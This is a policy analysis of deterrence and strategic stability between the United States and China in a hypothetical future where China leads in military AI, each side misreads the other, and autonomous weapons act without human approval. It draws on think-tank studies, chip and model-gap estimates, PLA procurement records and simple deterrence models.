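# Deterrence and strategic stability if China leads in military AI and the two powers misread each other

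## What does this future assume, and what do deterrence and stability mean?

Deterrence is the attempt to persuade an opponent not to act by threatening to punish the action or make it fail, and by promising restraint if the opponent complies. The United States and China, both nuclear-armed, depend on deterrence, and each hopes to discourage the other from using force over Taiwan, the self-governing island that Beijing claims and Washington arms. Strategic stability exists when neither side sees an advantage in striking first or rapidly building up its forces. Artificial intelligence affects both deterrence and stability because it can change how well armed forces find targets, how fast they act, and how much of each decision a person still makes.

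This future assumes that China has a clear lead in military AI, that China and the United States only partly understand each other's capabilities, and that their armed forces act with no human in the loop, meaning that weapons select and attack targets without a person approving each use of force. The Chinese lead is the most hypothetical of these assumptions, because as of December 2026 the United States is ahead in frontier AI models and chips. Rivals ordinarily have only partial knowledge of each other's capabilities, and a few weapons that select their own targets are already in use.

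### What each condition would look like

A lead in military AI needs a threshold, or every small advantage would count. The useful threshold is AI-enabled dominance, a lead large enough that one side expects to win most conventional (non-nuclear) engagements because of it. Stokes (2024) argued in *Military Artificial Intelligence, the People's Liberation Army, and U.S.-China Strategic Competition*, testimony to a commission that advises Congress on China, that the most likely source of risk was the overall military balance, which is hard to measure and never due to AI alone. Much of such a lead would be in routine support work. Stokes expected early gains for the People's Liberation Army (PLA), China's armed forces, in maintenance, logistics, training and decision support, where AI yields more military capability for each renminbi spent. There would also be gains in combat. Uncrewed aircraft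 that fly beside crewed ones would improve on what pilots can do alone, but Stokes thought a complete change in air combat would probably need fully autonomous aircraft, free of the limits of a human body.

The PLA also has a concept for using this advantage, which it calls multidomain precision warfare. American forces draw their strength from networks, but the links in those networks (satellites, data connections, supply systems) are also weak points. As Stokes explains it, China would attack the links rather than fight ship against ship. Finding the right link during a battle requires processing more information than a human staff can handle, so the PLA would use AI to do it. The PLA calls rebuilding its forces around AI "intelligentization". Dominance might mean that the PLA breaks American networks faster than American crews can repair or reroute them.

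Dominance in this sense requires more than a better model in a laboratory. *Superpowers and AGI* (2026), from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, argues that a country that builds artificial general intelligence (AGI) must still turn it into power by using it for particular tasks that it does more cheaply than the alternatives, and that this could sometimes fail. AGI here means AI that performs at a human level across a wide range of tasks. The scenario of a Chinese lead assumes that China has already turned its AI into power.

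Each power would have only partial knowledge of the other's military AI. A satellite photograph might show two hundred uncrewed aircraft on a Chinese airfield, but not whether they depend on a radio link to a pilot, which jamming could cut, or can keep fighting without one. Stokes notes that the absence of a crew indicates little about autonomy, and that battlefield software is even harder to observe from above. Chinese analysts would have the same trouble with American aircraft. Washington might overrate a modest Chinese lead or miss a large one, and those mistakes lead to different dangers. Governments may not fully understand their own systems either. Lonergan (2025), in *Exploring the Implications of Military Artificial Intelligence for Deterrence*, points out that even the engineers who build generative models struggle to trace how a model arrived at a given output.

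The condition about humans depends on the difference between three arrangements. With a human in the loop, a person must approve each use of force. With a human on the loop, the system acts by itself while a person watches and can stop it. With humans out of the loop, nobody can intervene in time. On a ship defending itself against missiles, for example, an officer may approve each interceptor or hold a veto while the system fires. If the system fires too fast for the officer to use the veto, the officer is out of the loop, even if official procedure includes a veto. A navy can end up with humans out of the loop without deciding to, because the missiles it faces get faster. Strictly, "no human in the loop" also covers supervised systems, but this future assumes that nobody can intervene.

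Some of this already exists. Vision of Humanity, the website of the Global Peace Index, reports that Russia has fielded the V2U, a loitering munition that searches for a target, identifies it without an operator, and crashes into it. The site also describes a demonstration in which one person controlled more than 200 autonomous drones. If that person spent ten seconds on each attack decision, approving one attack per drone would take over half an hour, so human approval of every attack is hardly practical with that many drones.

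The Belfer Center, a research center at Harvard, warns that technology optimists often underestimate how hard it is to field fully autonomous weapons. It expects American policymakers facing a Chinese blockade of Taiwan to limit these weapons to uses such as intelligence collection and smart mines, for fear of escalation. So the condition assumes that both countries have overcome engineering problems and considerable political reluctance to use the weapons more widely.

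In the simplest version of this future, conventional forces run without people, but leaders still decide whether to launch nuclear weapons. That exception reflects two commitments cited in *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability*, an essay in a national security journal. The Pentagon's 2022 Nuclear Posture Review promised a human in the loop for all actions critical to a president's decision to use nuclear weapons, and in November 2024 Presidents Biden and Xi agreed on human control over such weapons. Automation could still creep into nuclear command, control and communications (NC3), the systems that warn of attack and carry launch orders. A person who formally decides may also add little because of automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output when one should question it. The same essay describes American Patriot missile crews who fired on their own side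 in 2003 because they wrongly trusted the system's identification of friend and foe.

### Why the conditions can be pulled apart

Each condition could hold without the other two. The United States could lead while knowledge stayed partial and weapons stayed autonomous. China could lead by a margin that both governments measured correctly. Two equal rivals could let weapons fire without human approval. A rough way to test whether a claimed danger depends on one condition is to imagine that condition removed and see whether the danger remains. A malfunctioning drone that opens fire is also a danger between equals, so the Chinese lead is not its cause. The United States would still fear losing a conventional war even if a human approved every shot.

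In early 2023 the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), another Washington think tank, ran such a test to see whether knowing a rival's AI capabilities changes how people handle a crisis. It put 29 people with at least ten years of national security experience through a simulated crisis between two invented nuclear powers. According to CSIS's *Algorithmic Stability*, the designers randomly split the players into two groups and gave both the same briefing on the crisis, the military balance and their objectives. The only difference was that one group's intelligence estimate included the extent of the rival's AI capabilities. The rival's moves followed a fixed script, so a systematic difference between the groups would suggest that this knowledge had affected the players' decisions. With 29 players, though, only a large effect would show up reliably.

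Each condition can be assumed without the others, but in practice one may help bring about another. *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* argues that the more confident a nuclear-armed state is in its ability to retaliate, the less likely it is to integrate AI in dangerous ways. If a Chinese lead weakened American confidence in that ability, Washington might automate tasks it would otherwise have left to people. The essay acknowledges that there is little evidence this early, so its claim is best read as a reasoned prediction.

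### What makes a threat deter

A state can deter in two main ways. Deterrence by denial makes an attack likely to fail, for example with anti-ship missiles and mines that would sink an invasion fleet in the Taiwan Strait. Deterrence by punishment threatens to harm the attacker afterwards, through anything from sanctions to nuclear retaliation, even if the attack succeeds. Extended deterrence is a promise to defend an ally or partner, meant to deter attacks on it. The United States extends deterrence to Japan by treaty. It has no such treaty with Taiwan, and has long left open whether it would fight to defend the island.

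The American economist Thomas Schelling worked out much of the logic of deterrence during the Cold War. He distinguished deterrence, which protects the status quo, from compellence, which tries to make an opponent stop or undo something already under way. As Lonergan summarizes him, the deterring state must communicate its threat clearly and know what the opponent values. The opponent must believe the threat and also believe that it can avoid the threatened harm by complying.

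A little algebra shows why both beliefs matter. Say that an opponent would gain G by acting, and that punishment would cost it C. It puts the chance of punishment at p if it acts and at q if it holds back. Acting is worth G − pC to it, and holding back is worth −qC. It holds back when

(p − q) × C > G.

Credibility raises p, reassurance lowers q, and deterrence depends on the gap between them. Suppose G is 30, C is 100, and the opponent thinks punishment is 80 percent likely if it acts. If it thinks punishment is only 10 percent likely when it does not act, (p − q)C is 70, which exceeds G, and the threat works. If it comes to believe that punishment is 60 percent likely even when it does not act, (p − q)C falls to 20 and the threat no longer deters it, even though the threat is just as credible as before.

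Both p and q are the opponent's beliefs, so partial knowledge can distort either one. Automation can move them in opposite directions. Lonergan suggests that autonomous forces that are hard to recall may make a threat more believable but weaken reassurance.

### Stability and the decision to strike first

Scholars do not agree on what strategic stability covers. CNAS's *U.S.-China Competition and Military AI* (2023) therefore used "strategic risks" instead, meaning increased risks of armed conflict or the threat of nuclear war. The older term is still useful because it has two distinct parts. Crisis stability is the absence of pressure to strike first during a confrontation. Arms race stability is the absence of pressure to expand forces quickly in response to a rival. In a stable relationship, fear of the other side striking first does not push either government into war, but the two can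 still choose to fight over something they care about enough.

The pressure to strike first can be put in numbers. Let F be the cost a state expects if it strikes first, including whatever retaliation follows. Let S be the cost if the opponent strikes first, and let peace cost nothing. If the state puts the chance of an attack at p, waiting costs it p × S on average, while striking costs F. Striking becomes the cheaper choice when p × S is greater than F, or in other words when

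p > F/S.

With S at 100 and F at 60, a state strikes only if it thinks an attack is more than 60 percent likely. Suppose better sensors and faster drones let it destroy most of the opponent's forces before they can respond, so F falls to 20 and the threshold drops to 20 percent. A false alarm that raises its estimate to 30 percent would now lead it to strike, which it would not have done before. The state is no more aggressive than it was, since it still prefers peace to any other outcome.

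A state that has fallen behind can also have a threshold of 0.2, if F stays at 60 but the opponent's new weapons raise S to 300. Each side can also work out the other's threshold, and if it is low, that is a reason to raise its own estimate of how likely the other is to attack. Schelling called this the reciprocal fear of surprise attack.

Second-strike capability, meaning nuclear forces that can survive an attack and retaliate, has kept such fears in check between nuclear powers. Missiles on submarines and trucks serve this purpose because they are hard to find. If retaliation is certain, striking first saves almost nothing. With F at 95 and S at 100, a state would have to be nearly sure of an attack before it struck. Counterforce, meaning attacks on an opponent's nuclear forces rather than its cities, threatens second-strike capability. An AI system that could track submarines and mobile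 missiles would affect stability even if nobody ever used it.

Each of the three conditions affects the inequality differently. A Chinese lead would change F and S, the actual stakes. Partial knowledge would distort what each side believes about the stakes and about p. Taking humans out of the loop would add a chance of attacks that no leader ordered and leave less time to check whether an alarm is real. The model is crude, because no leader reduces nuclear war to one number, and because a government that expects to fall further behind every year loses ground even in peace.

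Wars can also grow without a decision to strike first. In inadvertent escalation, a conflict grows because one side's action affects the other in a way it did not intend. Stokes distinguishes this from two other ways uncrewed weapons could cause escalation. Leaders might escalate on purpose because sending a drone risks no crew, or a system might malfunction. In the inadvertent case, the drone does what its owner wanted, but the other government sees this as a provocation.

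China's expanding nuclear arsenal is a current example of a problem for arms race stability. The expansion has been observed, but the motive for it is inferred. Stokes reports that Chinese experts worry about American AI finding China's nuclear forces, and he suggests this may be one of several reasons for the build-up. If he is right, worry about a capability that remains largely theoretical has already helped to produce more warheads.

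The stability–instability paradox holds that nuclear weapons deter all-out war but make smaller conflicts more likely, because each side trusts the other not to use nuclear weapons over a limited fight. AI-enabled conventional dominance would matter most in those limited fights. Johnson (2024) criticizes the usual reading of the paradox for relying too much on nuclear stalemate to prevent unintentional nuclear use, and that reliance would be harder to justify with autonomous forces deployed.

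### Where the case sits among published scenarios

Researchers have already considered a Chinese lead in military AI. In 2023, CNAS set out five pathways by which military AI could raise the risk of conflict between the United States and China. The first is separate improvements that together give China a military edge. The others are AI's effects on decision-making and information; uncrewed autonomous systems; intelligence, surveillance and reconnaissance; and command, control and communications. Most of these pathways would exist whichever country led.

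The best-known nuclear scenarios do not consider which country leads in military AI. The Institute for Security and Technology's *AI, NC3, and Strategic Stability* served as the script for a workshop in Washington on April 10, 2025, where more than 60 officials, technical experts and members of civil society discussed four scenarios. The scenarios differ in how far states build AI into nuclear command, control and communications (NC3), and in what international norms and agreements govern its use.

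| World | AI in nuclear command | Rules between states | Human control |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Stability Zone | Deep, but with no power to alter or recommend target lists | A declaration begun by the United States and China, which most nuclear-armed states sign | Humans alone hold launch authority |
| AI Arms Race | Rapid, including target lists that update in real time | None | Survives in name while machines outpace it |
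| Human-Controlled Stability | Support work only, such as logistics and maintenance | Declarations and reporting, hard to verify | Firm in policy, with some silent drift |
| Asymmetric Instability | Heavy in Russia, Pakistan and North Korea; cautious in the United States and China | Norms that the three heavy users ignore | Often weak in those three states |

China does not dominate any of these worlds. Even in the world built on asymmetry, Washington and Beijing are both on the cautious side. The arms race world comes closest to meeting the other two conditions, since states deliberately keep their doctrine ambiguous and human oversight is weakening, but no country is clearly ahead.

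Scenarios in which China leads tend to be about something other than deterrence. RAND, a research organization with long ties to the Pentagon, has published two. *AI and Geopolitics* (Pavel, Ke and colleagues, 2023) includes a "Chinese Surprise" scenario, in which foreign governments overlook Chinese progress until a breakthrough makes American leaders fear an asymmetric military advantage. The scenario combines a Chinese lead with a misjudgment, but it doesn't explore what happens after that fear sets in. *How Artificial General Intelligence Could Affect the Rise and Fall of Nations* (Pavel, Ke and colleagues, 2025) describes eight futures, one of which, "Authoritarian Advantage", is about surveillance exports, industrial robots and influence abroad. *Limited Nuclear War Over Taiwan* (Keay and Peters, 2026) reports on an exercise that did study a Chinese advantage, in a war set in 2030.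 The advantage was in non-strategic nuclear weapons, which are meant for the battlefield, and it narrowed the other side's options.

The nearest match to this future, with both a Chinese lead and a serious misreading, comes from a wargame for the US Air Force. *Setting the Stage* (Singer and Cole, 2026), the game's background reading, is a set of fictional conversations between an officer and a military language model in 2030 and 2035. By 2035 the PLA has gained so much ground that the model rates it highly likely to destroy 94 percent of American military assets and bases in the region within a day. War breaks out because a Chinese forecasting system, a "digital twin", wrongly predicts that the United States is about to attack first in defense of the Philippines. Intelligentization has given the PLA some autonomous decision-making, but people still deliberate on the American side, where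 the officer is preparing a commander for a Cabinet-level meeting 72 hours before the fighting. The text was written to provoke new thinking about Air Force doctrine, and the 94 percent figure is a plot detail.

No published exercise appears to set all three conditions at once. The evidence on each comes from separate studies, and combining them requires inference. A misreading that two cautious governments could resolve in three days might go very differently if the military balance were lopsided and no people were in the loop.

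## How close is China to leading in military AI?

On the public evidence of late 2026, China does not lead in military AI. Most estimates put its best models four to nine months behind American ones, and its shortage of advanced chips is a far more serious weakness. China is stronger in manufacturing, especially of small drones, and its armed forces have been quick to try commercial software. How much AI either country's units actually use is the least known part of the balance, and it probably matters more than who has the best model.

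### The gap in models

Estimates of the gap depend on what the tester measures. In April 2026 CAISI (2026), the US government's AI testing center, put the Chinese model DeepSeek V4 Pro about eight months behind the frontier. Three months later the Chinese company Moonshot AI released Kimi K3, which suggested the gap might be smaller. According to Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026), Kimi K3 beat the newest models from Anthropic and OpenAI at front-end coding, or building the part of a website that users see. In a broader ranking of text answers, it finished ahead of the model that had been Anthropic's flagship until June, and it cost 40 percent less.

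In hacking tests, however, Kimi K3 performed significantly below the most recent frontier models, according to CAISI and its British counterpart in *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). Its overall score was 32.2 percent, against an average of 76.2 percent for the top American models (Shen, *China’s Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows*, 2026). The hacking result is more relevant to the military balance than skill at laying out web pages, because breaking into networks is a military task.

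EconoTimes reported in December that Moonshot's newer model had matched one proprietary American model within 93 days, but still trailed the best by 11 to 12 points on an independent index (*Moonshot AI's Kimi K3.1 Pro Reached a Proprietary U.S. Model Level*, 2026). Tom's Hardware reports that Mozilla, the maker of the Firefox browser, estimates that China's open-weight models lag by four months (*China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind*). The state newspaper China Daily put the difference in performance at around 3 percent (*China narrowing AI gap with US*, 2026). Gaps of 3 percent and several months can both be right, because months of progress add only a few points on a test where every strong model scores near the maximum.

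CAISI compares models that companies have released. The true gap could be wider or narrower if a laboratory or government has an unreleased model.

### The gap in chips

Huawei, China's leading designer of AI chips, will make about 1.5 million of them in 2026, against roughly 6 million from the American company Nvidia. Somala and Bye (2026), in *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?*, estimate that Huawei's flagship chip has about a seventh of the performance of Nvidia's B300. With a quarter as many chips at a seventh of the performance, Huawei would produce roughly 25 times less computing power than Nvidia. US export controls keep China from buying the lithography machines that print the densest chips, and Somala and Bye doubt that Chinese firms will produce such machines before 2030. They expect Huawei to stay about four years behind Nvidia until then.

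China's shortage of computing power is evident at one of its largest AI data centers, Horinger in Inner Mongolia, which has about 7 percent of the capacity of the world's largest, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee. Cottier and Bye (2026) estimated Horinger's capacity in *What Huawei’s Horinger data center reveals about China’s compute gap*, a November study for the research group Epoch AI. They used satellite photographs to measure the cooling equipment on the roofs, because the heat that a building can shed limits the electricity its computers can use. From the power capacity and Huawei's sales, they worked out which chips were probably inside. They estimated that the chips were equivalent to 81,000 Nvidia H100s, a chip that first shipped in 2022 and now serves as a common unit of computing capacity.

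The estimate is rough, with a 90 percent confidence interval from 36,000 to 141,000, but even the top of that range would be only about 12 percent of the figure for Colossus 2. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* projects that the site will grow by about three-quarters by early 2028, which would not narrow the gap much.

Dan Wang, in the Hoover Institution's *America and China*, puts total American computing capacity at about seven times China's, and Parrack (2026), in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, puts it at nine times. The national gap is smaller than Huawei's gap with Nvidia partly because Chinese laboratories also use American chips, some of which they rent or smuggle.

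Electricity is the one part of the data center business where China is far ahead. Wang reports that China has added nearly 2,000 gigawatts of generating capacity since 2020, while the United States added about 200. If China ever solved its chip problem, it could power the new data centers quickly. Wang used to think this advantage would favor China in the long run but no longer does, mainly because the gap in computing capacity keeps widening.

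### What the PLA has bought and what it has only shown

The PLA describes its modernization as three overlapping phases. Mechanization gave it modern ships, tanks and aircraft. Informatization connected them with data links. Intelligentization, the phase now under way, adds AI to speed up decisions and automate operations. *China's AI Arsenal* (Bresnick, Probasco and McFaul, 2026) reports that Chinese strategists expect AI to bring a revolution in military affairs, and that Beijing expects the advantage to go to whichever military develops and adopts it better.

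China's most public display of military AI came at the Victory Day parade in September 2025, where the PLA showed uncrewed ground vehicles, aerial and underwater drones, and autonomous jets designed to fly alongside piloted ones. Spectators could see that the hardware exists, but not how many of the jets China has or whether any squadron has trained with them. Experts interviewed for Euronews' *'AI is the key to global power status'* (2026) said that the extent of China's military AI was unclear despite such displays.

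Procurement records are a useful source on China's military AI. In *China's Military AI Wish List*, Probasco, Bresnick and McFaul (2026) of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) studied more than 9,000 AI-related requests for proposals that the PLA published in 2023 and 2024. These are public notices inviting companies to bid for contracts. In one, the PLA asked for a system that could control more than 80 aircraft at once over distances of more than 200 miles. In others, it sought software to find American ships and submarines, jam satellite communications, or predict political unrest from news reports and social media.

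None of the requests was for a major weapons system. Most had small budgets, and many set deadlines of three to six months, which suggests that the PLA was buying prototypes to see what worked. The CSET researchers could not tell which projects succeeded or whether any unit adopted the results.

More recent documents involve large language models. McFaul and Bresnick's *The National Security Case for Limiting China's Access to Advanced U.S. Compute* describes a request for a DeepSeek-based system to command a group of uncrewed vehicles, and another for a cyber training range with "intelligent attack" functions. In May 2025 a PLA laboratory asked for sixteen Nvidia H100 chips, which export controls are supposed to prevent it from getting. Those chips would provide about one five-thousandth of the computing power at Horinger. There are hundreds of such requests for American-designed hardware,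 but nobody has been able to add up how much the PLA received.

The CSET findings support different conclusions about different systems:

| Capability | Furthest stage with public evidence |
|---|---|
| Sensors in the ocean and in space that monitor undersea activity | Deployed |
| AI simulations of battlefields for training | In use |
| Commercial language models such as DeepSeek | In some military use, scale unknown |
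| Jets that fly alongside piloted aircraft | Displayed in September 2025 |
| Swarms that find and attack targets together | In development |
| Control of more than 80 aircraft at long range | Requested from industry |
| Tracking American submarines worldwide | A stated goal |

The PLA has its own worries about this program. Bresnick and colleagues write that China's leaders distrust the military's chain of command and fear that it could not keep up in a fast-moving war. The PLA wants AI to advise officers partly because it doubts their judgment, but officers who lack the experience to make good decisions may also fail to notice bad recommendations. Chinese scholars also often write about how hard it is to secure military networks, and a breach would do more harm to a force that depends on AI. Many procurement notices require domestic technology, which suggests that Beijing sees its reliance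 on foreign suppliers as a weakness.

Military AI needs training data that nobody can collect from the internet, such as classified images of weapons and the electromagnetic signatures of enemy radars. American analysts say the PLA lacks many of these data sets and has little recent combat experience from which to build them.

### Why the better model may not win

Probasco and colleagues warn that an American lead in generative AI does not guarantee that the US military will use AI better than the PLA. Before a model can help in a battle near Taiwan, someone has to connect it to sensors and weapons, train it on military data, secure it against hackers, and teach crews when to trust it.

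A weaker model could produce a stronger force if more units use it. Suppose the best model is worth 100 points to a unit that uses it, and a model some months older is worth 80. If 20 percent of American units use the best model, the average gain across the American force is 20 points. If 50 percent of Chinese units use the older one, the average Chinese gain is 40 points. At these values, China gains more on average whenever the share of its units using AI is more than 1.25 times the American share. The numbers are invented, but the difference in quality between models a few months apart is plausibly much smaller than the possible difference in adoption.

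The calculation works best for tasks such as maintenance and logistics, where a slightly worse answer is still useful. It fails where the two sides' models compete directly. If an American model finds a software flaw and the defenders fix it, China cannot exploit that flaw when its own model becomes able to find it eight months later. The large gap in hacking scores therefore matters more than the average gap in model quality would suggest.

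Parrack gives another reason to doubt that adoption can make up for a lack of chips. Running AI also takes computing power, so a country with nine times as much can put many more AI workers into its economy and, if necessary, its military. This argument seems right for planning, intelligence analysis and cyber operations, which can run in distant data centers. It is less convincing for drones, because a drone that loses its radio link to jamming has to rely on its own small processor.

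The United States also has trouble getting its best models to its own forces. In early 2026 the US government declared Anthropic, a leading AI company, a supply chain risk. Bresnick and colleagues write that this effectively barred it from government work. They still credit the US military with advantages in computing power, technical talent and operational experience. They expect China's efforts to keep the gap between the two militaries narrow, but do not predict that China will overtake the United States.

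### How China could lead without the best models

China could get ahead in some kinds of fighting by adopting AI faster or building more drones. Open or stolen models would help it less, because copying a rival's model would at most let China match it. A large change in the supply of chips could shift the balance in either country's favor.

**Faster adoption** looks like the most plausible route to a Chinese lead. Short contracts let the PLA test many ideas cheaply and drop the failures, while the American acquisition system has been notoriously slow. But the evidence is mostly about how fast the PLA requests systems, not how fast it adopts them. Many of its notices also require bidders to have at least three years of operating experience, which shuts out new companies. The PLA has made exceptions, however, for models from DeepSeek, which started in 2023. Meanwhile, Congress included measures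 to speed up purchasing in its 2026 defense law, and the Pentagon's Replicator program aims to acquire thousands of cheap, expendable drones.

**Mass production of drones.** The world's biggest maker of consumer drones, DJI, is Chinese, and the PLA has asked for DJI products and large quantities of other small, cheap drones. The shortage of data center chips matters less for drones, since they can recognize targets with a much less powerful processor.

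Under Frederick Lanchester's square law, a standard model of attrition from the First World War, a force's strength is the quality of each unit multiplied by the square of the number of units. If each American drone were three times as effective as a Chinese one, China would need only about 1.7 times as many to match them, because 1.7 squared is roughly three. The law assumes that every drone can reach every opponent, but small drones have short ranges. The Taiwan Strait is about 130 kilometers wide at its narrowest, and the main American bases are much farther away. Mass production would therefore help China most near Taiwan, and least against ships and airfields deep in the Pacific. Bresnick and colleagues also point to Ukraine, where training operators quickly and keeping drones from destroying others on their own side have mattered as much as the drones themselves.

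Companies such as DeepSeek and Moonshot publish their models' weights, the numbers a model learns in training, so anyone can download and run them. The PLA has asked for DeepSeek models to translate documents, pull out key information and compare images. A model eight months behind the frontier is probably good enough for these tasks. But the Pentagon can download the same weights, so open models could make American superiority irrelevant for routine work without giving China a lead.

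If Chinese laboratories are eight months behind, stealing the weights of a leading American model would bring them level at once but save them eight months at most. They would still need chips to run the model, and they would have to keep stealing to keep up. The theft might do more lasting damage to American security, because engineers with a model's weights can take their time searching for inputs that fool it. A theft might also never become public, so the lack of a confirmed case would prove little. Distillation, a milder kind of copying, trains one model on the outputs of another. McFaul and Bresnick mention reports that DeepSeek and other Chinese laboratories have distilled American models.

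The Taiwanese company TSMC makes Nvidia's chips, so a war over Taiwan or a blockade of it could stop most deliveries. The chips already in American data centers would keep working. If the United States started with nine times China's computing power but added no more, and China's doubled every year, China would catch up in a little over three years. That would be too late to decide a short war, but it could greatly change a long rivalry.

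American policy could narrow the gap faster. In December 2025 the Trump administration opened a way to license sales of Nvidia's H200 chip to China. The Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, calculated in *China's AI Chip Deficit* that exporting three million H200s in 2026 would give China more computing power than it could produce at home until 2028 or 2029. Beijing has reason to limit purchases because it wants its laboratories to buy Chinese chips. Smuggling in parts for Chinese chips would narrow the gap much less. Epoch AI estimates that even if Huawei smuggled in ten times China's entire 2028 supply of usable high-bandwidth memory, which AI chips need in large amounts, its output would reach only about 11 percent of Nvidia's.

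### What experts expect by 2035

Foreign policy experts disagree about whether a few countries will keep control of the most advanced AI. CFR surveyed its members and partner institutions between April 30 and June 16, 2026, and received 362 responses, 237 of them covering every section. Brandt and Segal report in *How Experts Think AI Will Change the Global Balance of Power* that 46 percent expected only two or three actors to be able to build frontier models in 2035. The other 54 percent expected the ability to spread to dozens of states and other groups.

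Respondents were split almost evenly, but they held their views firmly. Only 10 percent chose a score between forty and sixty on a scale from zero to one hundred. Among those aged 35 to 49, 61 percent expected concentration, compared with 32 percent of those aged 65 and over.

Neither outcome would by itself mean that China leads. In a concentrated world, China might be ahead, behind or level. In a diffused world, anyone would find it hard to keep a lead in models, and adoption and manufacturing would matter more, which could suit China. More than 65 percent of respondents thought that a major open-source release of a frontier model would push the world toward diffusion. Moonshot announced an open release of Kimi K3 a month after the survey closed, so some respondents might answer differently now.

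Respondents thought that building AI into military systems makes conflict between great powers more likely. Their reasons included loss of control over autonomous systems, faster cyberattacks, and rushed decisions that lead to miscalculation. These dangers do not depend on China being ahead. Of the respondents who gave their location, 84 percent were in North America and 3 percent in East Asia and the Pacific. The survey reflects what CFR's circle believes and is a poor guide to what people in Beijing expect.

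### Signs that China is pulling ahead

Another military parade or a Chinese model at the top of a general ranking would be weak evidence of a military lead. The evidence would be much stronger if a Chinese model matched the best American ones in the British and American hacking tests, because the measured gap is widest there.

Adoption would show in what the PLA orders after its trials. Large repeat orders, with money for spare parts and crew training, would suggest that a prototype had worked and that units were getting it. Unscripted exercises in which drone swarms kept fighting through heavy jamming would be stronger evidence. Outsiders may find the orders harder to track because the notices that Probasco and colleagues studied are no longer accessible online.

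Huawei plans to bring its method of stacking circuits vertically to its AI chips in 2030. Forecasts of a lasting gap in chips will have been too confident if Huawei does this sooner, if China builds a working machine for printing the densest chips, or if the United States approves H200 sales in the millions. Epoch AI's projection for Horinger can be checked in early 2028, though it is a smaller test.

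Some of the evidence would come from the United States. If Replicator's drones arrived late or in small numbers, or if disputes kept American forces from using the best models, China could gain ground without any breakthrough. AI-enabled dominance also depends on what commanders expect in a fight. If American commanders began telling Congress that they expected to lose most engagements with the PLA because of Chinese AI, China would be close to the threshold for dominance, regardless of benchmark results.

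## Why might Washington and Beijing misjudge each other's military AI?

Washington and Beijing can use secret intelligence to learn more about each other's military AI than the public knows, but it can only partly show them how capable the systems are. Much of what makes an AI system effective is software and data that satellites cannot photograph, and even its owner may not know how it will perform in a war. Both governments also have reasons to hide or exaggerate their capabilities. Misjudgment would be most dangerous if both sides expected to win, because they might then find no compromise that both prefer to fighting.

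### Why AI is harder to count than missiles

An intercontinental ballistic missile needs a factory, a launch site and test flights, and a rival can watch for all of them. AI leaves some physical traces too, such as the rooftop cooling equipment that Epoch AI used to estimate the capacity of the Horinger data center. But the cooling equipment looks the same whether the data center's computers run a shopping assistant or plan air strikes. A software update can also change a drone's capabilities overnight without changing its appearance.

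Even an accurate count of AI weapons would be less useful to planners than a count of missiles. Suppose China has 100 missiles, and each has an independent 80 percent chance of working. About 80 will work, and American planners can prepare for roughly that number. Now suppose China has 100 drones that all run the same program, and there is an 80 percent chance that the program can cope with American jamming. The average number that work is still 80, but the actual number will probably be close to either 100 or zero.

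Performance also depends on training data, which outsiders rarely see. *Dispatch from the 2024 STRATCOM Deterrence Symposium* (Krause, Peh and Warren, 2024) reports that speakers at the US military conference worried that poor data could lead AI systems to recommend escalation. To judge each other's targeting systems, American and Chinese analysts would need to know which ships, radars and weather conditions the systems were trained on.

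Tests may not show even the country that runs them how well its military AI would work in combat. *Don't Bet the Future on Winning an AI Arms Race*, an essay on AI strategy, argues that systems which excel in controlled conditions often fail badly against an opponent who is trying to defeat them. It points out that tanks, radar and, more recently, small drones all performed unexpectedly when first used in combat.

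Appearances can mislead as well. Holmes (2020), who teaches at the US Naval War College, recalls in *Article Review 145* that Soviet warships carried their missiles and guns on the upper decks, in plain view. American ships stored missiles inside the hull and looked weaker, although their technology was far superior. Holmes sees the same problem with China's new destroyers, which look like American ones but may or may not be as capable. The autonomous jets in Beijing's 2025 parade are even harder to judge, because their value depends mostly on software.

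Some capabilities leave no visible trace. On December 5, 2026, Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI announced that their researchers had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet while testing unreleased models. The companies had already told the US government. They restricted access to the findings and withheld their methods and the exact dates of discovery. They said the weaknesses posed no immediate threat to the public and did not affect newer post-quantum encryption standards.

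This discovery involved no launch or construction site that could have alerted China. Chinese officials would now have to guess which algorithms are weak, how long Washington has known, and whether American intelligence agencies have used the knowledge. American officials cannot rule out that a Chinese laboratory has found the same weaknesses, and the companies noted that laboratories outside the United States are also doing research. Even people close to events struggled to judge the news. *The world is not ending* (Caputo, Pantazi and Kay, 2026) describes a week of conflicting warnings that rattled markets.

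China has kept secrets of this kind too. In the campaign known as Volt Typhoon, Chinese hackers spent years inside critical American infrastructure before they were discovered in 2023. During those years, American analysts would have underestimated both China's cyber power and their own country's vulnerability.

### Showing a capability or hiding it

A government has to show some of its strength to deter a rival, but revealing a capability can make it useless. *Invisible Doomsday Machines* (Green and Long, 2017) uses the term "clandestine capabilities" for those that may stop working once an opponent learns about them. A cyberattack, unlike a tank, may fail if the enemy knows about it, because the enemy can fix the flaw it relies on. In the 1960s the United States was very good at tracking Soviet missile submarines and kept this secret. After a spy ring told Moscow, the United States needed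 years to recover even part of the ability.

A state that reveals a military capability can deter an opponent with it, but the opponent can then counter it. Keeping the capability secret may help the state win battles, but it deters nobody. Simply announcing a secret weapon does not solve the problem, because a rival has every reason to suspect a bluff.

Green and Long suggest that before revealing a capability, a state should ask whether it has anything else that could do the same job and how easily the opponent could counter it. In the early 1980s, according to East German intelligence, the United States developed a program called CANOPY WING to interfere with Soviet military command systems. Secrecy made sense because the program was valuable and the Soviets could probably have fixed the weakness fairly cheaply. But after a Soviet fighter shot down a Korean airliner in 1983, Washington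 released intercepted Soviet radio messages. It had other ways to listen, and changing Soviet communications would have been slow and expensive.

By this test, states should usually show their drones and hide their software. A rival needs years to build enough interceptors to stop a large drone fleet, but it might defeat a target-recognition program with a new paint pattern once it knew how the program worked. Each government would then estimate the military balance from what the other chose to reveal, which would include much of the hardware but little of the software that determines how well it fights.

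It is sometimes possible to disclose a capability without disclosing how it works. In the 1980s the United States let the Soviet Union know that American stealth aircraft were effective, while apparently feeding Soviet spies false information about how they worked. Green and Long cite a 1988 CIA assessment that found no evidence of a Soviet countermeasure. The cryptography announcement also disclosed a result without the method, although its stated purpose was to get people to change their encryption.

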